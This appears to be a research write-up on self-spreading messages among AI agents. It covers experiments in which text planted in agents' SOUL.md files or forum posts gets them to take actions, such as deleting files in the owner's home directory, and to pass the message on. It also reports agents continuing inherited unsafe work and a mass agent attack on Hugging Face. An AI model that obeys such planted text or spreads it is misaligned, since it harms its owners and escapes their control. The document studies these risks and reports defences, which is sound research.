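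### A chain of meetings

To test onward invitations directly, the researchers arranged a chain of meetings between pairs of agents:

1. They put a message in the SOUL.md of a founding agent.
2. The founder met a batch of new agents in separate sessions. Each agent had ten turns and could choose whether to write to the other.
3. After each meeting, a language model checked whether the new agent's files reflected the message and would probably lead it to pass the message on.
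4. The software erased the conversation, so a recruit kept only its files.
5. The recruits met the next batch of new agents, and the process started again.

The number of meetings stayed the same at each hop. If 10 of 20 meetings succeeded, for example, each of the 10 recruits would have two meetings at the next hop. The founder took part only in the first round, so any later spread came from recruits.

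Like agents on Moltbook, each new agent had a SOUL.md that it could edit, in this case OpenClaw's standard version.

Some messages promoted a belief, and four others asked for an action, ranging from creating a file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting files from the owner's home directory. All four of these action requests spread over several hops on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The success rate fell slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. In a longer test, in which only SOUL.md survived between meetings, all four were still spreading after 20 hops. An agent that has been recruited can therefore recruit others, at least under these conditions.

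### When a movement grows

Suppose each recruited agent meets *n* others that have not joined, and recruits each with probability *p*. It then recruits *n* × *p* agents on average, and the movement grows if

*n* × *p* > 1

In other words, each recruit needs more than 1/*p* meetings. In the chain, *p* depended heavily on where a recruit had saved the message.

| | Message in SOUL.md | Message in another file |
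|---|---|---|
| Share of recruits | 88% | 12% |
| Meetings that produced a new recruit | 55% | 17% |
| Meetings that failed because of the recruit | 23% | 68% |
| Meetings that failed because of the other agent | 22% | 14% |
| Meetings needed to break even (1/*p*) | 1.8 | 5.9 |

Agents that carried the message in SOUL.md therefore needed about two meetings each to sustain the movement, while those that carried it in another file needed about six. With two meetings each, the SOUL.md carriers would recruit an average of 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 agents, so every generation would be 10% larger than the one before. With three meetings, they would recruit 1.65 each, and the tenth generation would have about 150 recruits for each founder. If every recruit kept the message in another file and had two meetings, each founder would produce an average of about half a recruit across all generations.

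Most of the gap between 55% and 17% came from recruits that never raised the subject. When agents with the message in another file tried to pass it on, they succeeded a little over half the time, compared with about 71% for those with the message in SOUL.md. The software shows agents their SOUL.md in every session, but they have to open other files themselves, and they often missed or dismissed the instructions there. A Moltbook agent that recorded its group membership only in an ordinary note would probably have been a poor recruiter.

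The condition describes averages, so a young movement can easily die out by bad luck even when *n* × *p* is above 1. If each agent has two meetings and a 55% chance of success in each, the founder fails in both about 20% of the time. Counting later failures, a movement that starts with one agent dies out about 67% of the time. With three meetings each, the risk falls to about 15%. One failed invitation on Moltbook therefore does not show that similar invitations cannot spread.

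Growth also slows as agents join, because recruits increasingly meet agents that are already members. If each recruit met three agents at random and had a 55% success rate, the number of new recruits would start to fall once about 39% of the population had joined.

Agents can also leave. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe unsafe behaviour as spreading when agents adopt it faster than they abandon it or someone contains it. On Moltbook, an owner could end an agent's membership by deleting a few lines from SOUL.md, which would give the agent fewer chances to recruit others.

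Wu and colleagues also tested whether agents would continue unsafe work that another model had begun. The agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of cases on normal tasks and in 40–95% of cases when they inherited unsafe work. An agent that would never start a movement might therefore still join one. However, the researchers supplied the unsafe work themselves and did not show it spreading through a chain of agents.

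### What made agents easier or harder to recruit

Some models were much easier to recruit than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the action messages even when the researchers put them in its SOUL.md. It removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its SOUL.md was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to recruit as Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, so more capable models were not reliably harder to recruit.

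The researchers developed their messages on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models may look more resistant than they are. But the messages they tried to develop for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed.

Moltbook agents ran on many different models, which makes a long chain less likely because some models may resist the invitation. If half the agents a recruit met could not be recruited and it recruited the others at the 55% rate, it would need to meet almost four agents, instead of about two, to recruit one on average.

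Harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones. In the coding project, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rejected AI supremacy, but Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 were susceptible to it. In the chain, Claude Haiku 4.5 never spread a harmful ideology, but it did spread harmful actions when the message presented them as useful. This suggests that it was more likely to reject a message for openly harmful aims than for harmful results.

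Agents with little to do were the easiest to recruit. Recruitment was more likely when an agent's SOUL.md was empty and less likely when the agent had a list of coding tasks. The tasks worked mainly by distracting recruits, who turned to the work in their files and did not pass the message on. A strong persona did not reliably prevent recruitment, and one agent with a pirate persona accepted the message and replied in character.

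A Moltbook agent that wakes up with only a visit to the site on its checklist resembles the idle agents, while one whose owner uses it for work all day may never return to what it read.

In another variation, the researchers told agents that they belonged to an agent network and should use the session to talk to others. This prompt, modelled on Moltbook's heartbeat, made the agents more suspicious of messages, and the recruitment rate fell substantially. The 55% figure is therefore probably too high for Moltbook, even for agents running on the same models.

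A short warning added to SOUL.md had the strongest effect. It described self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. None of the action messages spread among agents with this warning. The researchers then developed more than 150 other messages to overcome it on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got past the first hop. In many of the meetings, the warned agent persuaded the recruiter to rewrite its own SOUL.md.

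Moltbook's operators could have sent agents a similar warning through heartbeat.md. It might have worked less well there, because an agent reads that file only when it visits the site.

Many of the messages also dealt with consciousness, memory and continuity, even when their aim was unrelated. Five of the six models asked to write such messages often used several of these themes, so models seem to associate them with ideas that spread. Harmful ideologies usually became less successful when rewritten without these themes, but the effect on action messages was inconsistent. The Church of Molt's concern with memory may therefore have helped it a little.

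### How ideas changed in the retelling

A message could keep spreading after its original idea had largely disappeared. To measure this, the researchers passed ideologies along chains of up to ten hops and kept every agent likely to pass something on, regardless of what it now believed. They then asked the recruits questions designed to reveal the original ideology and scored the answers from 0 to 2. In some chains, the scores fell steadily while the recruitment rate stayed roughly level.

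The changes usually made the idea milder:

- A call for AI rights became a practice of treating the next agent as if it mattered.
- A claim of American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on ordinary computer hardware and Linux.
- AI supremacy merged with the helpful tone of OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md and became a promise to wait for human instructions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents often added the message to their existing SOUL.md instead of replacing the file, which mixed the new idea with the old persona. Agents also retold the message in their own words, often in a form that the next agent would accept more easily. Ideas lasted longer when agents copied the text exactly.

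For two of the four actions, some altered versions of the message had a higher recruitment rate than the original. The researchers found this by collecting the versions that survived after 20 hops and testing each in 50 more meetings. An invitation could therefore improve without anyone planning it, but only if the chain lasted long enough for better versions to emerge.

An idea can also spread without an open invitation. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) biased one agent in a network of six towards a concept, using text that seemed unrelated to the concept. The bias weakened as it spread but persisted throughout the network. Such influence would be hard to find on Moltbook, because no agent would have asked another to join anything.

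Drift makes membership counts harder to interpret. Two agents could both call themselves Crustafarians even if one had copied the creed into SOUL.md and the other had kept only a vague liking for molting. A researcher who searched for the creed's original wording might miss the second agent.

### How realistic the experiments were

Papadopoulos and colleagues call their set-ups "somewhat artificial" and acknowledge that several features may have affected the results. The agents mostly started with empty workspaces, so they had little to do except talk. They could exchange messages for ten turns or more, but real agents' contacts may be much shorter. They could also edit SOUL.md, which not every agent system allows. All three features probably made recruitment easier, and the first two are less typical of Moltbook than the third.

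Other limitations could have hidden a risk. The agents had few tools and little time, so the researchers could not see what a recruit might do over weeks. A language model helped write all the messages, and a person or a different method might have produced better ones. The experiments also did not cover ideas that arise among agents without a designer, as admirers believe the Church of Molt did.

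Most of the tests used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, partly because these models were fast and relatively easy to recruit. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison between models. The researchers have published their code, and their results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are not favorable to Anthropic.

### A local copy of Moltbook

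To get closer to the real site, the researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook called Clawstagram. Six agents running on Claude and Gemini models first filled it with posts and comments. They often wrote about consciousness and digital souls without being told to.

In the first phase of each test, a new agent visited the site while the newest post contained the researchers' message. If the agent saved the message in its files, the software erased the agent's context, moved the site's clock forward two hours and added new posts. In the second phase, the agent visited again. If it wrote a post that passed the message on, that post became the invitation for the next new agent.

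This test includes every step that recruitment through Moltbook posts requires. The invited agent has to find the post among others, save its content, recall it on a later visit and write an invitation that persuades an agent it doesn't know.

No message that relied on posts alone recruited an agent at the second hop. Some recruited the first agent, on both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but the posts these recruits wrote were too weak to recruit anyone else. The result was the same with empty SOUL.md files and with a harmless message about belonging to the agent network. One recruit turned a simple welcoming custom into a long reflection on consciousness, and a reader could hardly have worked out from it what to do.

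The researchers had some success when they combined a post with an install script. The script overwrote the SOUL.md and memory of any agent that ran it, so the message no longer depended on the agent copying it correctly. Such posts spread the message from one agent to the next about 60% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time on GPT-5.4. The same message did not work on Claude Haiku 4.5.

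This version used an install command to change SOUL.md, as the Church of Molt's skill did. It shows less about persuasion, because an agent only had to decide to install the tool that came with the script. The researchers did not test this version over several hops.

The copy differed from Moltbook in ways that could have reduced spread. It had few agents, and nobody else posted during a visit. On its second visit, an agent often recognised the same names and may have seen little point in inviting them again. The existing posts were also unusually philosophical, which probably encouraged recruits to rewrite a plain message as philosophy.

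Other differences favoured the message. On the copy, it was always the newest post when the invited agent arrived, while on Moltbook an invitation had to compete with thousands of others. Papadopoulos and colleagues think a message spread more easily on their copy than it would have on the real site.

The chance of recruiting any one reader may be low, but a forum post can have many readers. If 200 agents read each recruit's post, the movement grows as long as more than one in 200 joins and posts an equally effective invitation. A small experiment would probably miss such a low rate. Even if 300 agents in a row had ignored a message, a true rate of 1% would still be plausible, which would be enough for growth if each post had more than 100 readers. The failure on the copy therefore rules out easy spread from one agent to the next, but not slow spread through posts with large audiences.

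A later experiment shows that messages can spread without weakening if something restores them along the way. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that had no direct contact and only read and wrote documents that their users exchanged. An outside service controlled by the attacker restored the injected instructions at each step. In larger simulated groups, the instructions reached 60–80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight hops. Without the service, the text degraded with every hop, much as the posts on Clawstagram did.

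These assistants passed the instructions on while doing ordinary work for their users, and none had joined a cause, so the result is more relevant to prompt injection than to the founding of religions. It does suggest that an invitation spreads further when something other than the agents' own retelling, such as a website or an install script, keeps the text intact.

### Attempts on Moltbook itself

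In their search of real Moltbook posts, Papadopoulos and colleagues examined the Church of Molt and other attempts to get agents to spread something. They used keywords to find about 35,000 candidate posts, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to narrow these to about 2,000 posts by about 400 authors.

The researchers matched these with related posts by links or names, by wording and by meaning, and all three methods produced essentially the same groups. In each group, one or a few accounts had written most or all of the posts.

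The clearest case apart from the Church of Molt was a campaign for a submolt called m/askmoltys. Its posts asked agents to write there, to repeat the invitation in later posts and to save the request in memory. Seven accounts that posted at equal rates produced most of the activity, and the researchers think one person probably ran them all.

Some other accounts reposted the invitation, apparently because they had followed the instructions. If these were agents with different owners, they were recruited and then passed the invitation on, which is rare among the documented cases on Moltbook. But there is no sign that they recruited anyone. The campaign depended on its original seven accounts, and when those stopped posting, the others soon stopped too. The growth condition was not met, because *n* × *p* was below 1.

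Even the reposts are uncertain evidence of recruitment, because the researchers distinguished them from the seven accounts only by their less regular timing.

The search would have found a large movement that kept its wording, but it could have missed smaller ones, and it did not cover comments or private messages. Its keywords covered explicit requests to spread something, so it could also have missed subtler invitations. If agents retold an idea in new words, the search might not have grouped their posts with the original.

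The researchers call their analysis rough and conclude that probably no mind virus spread successfully on Moltbook. They add that someone who wants to promote an idea there has little need for one. Any post can reach any agent, so flooding the site with automated posts is easier than designing a message that agents will pass on.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, describes key events using the agents' transcripts and messages. No outside researcher has such records for the agents on Moltbook.
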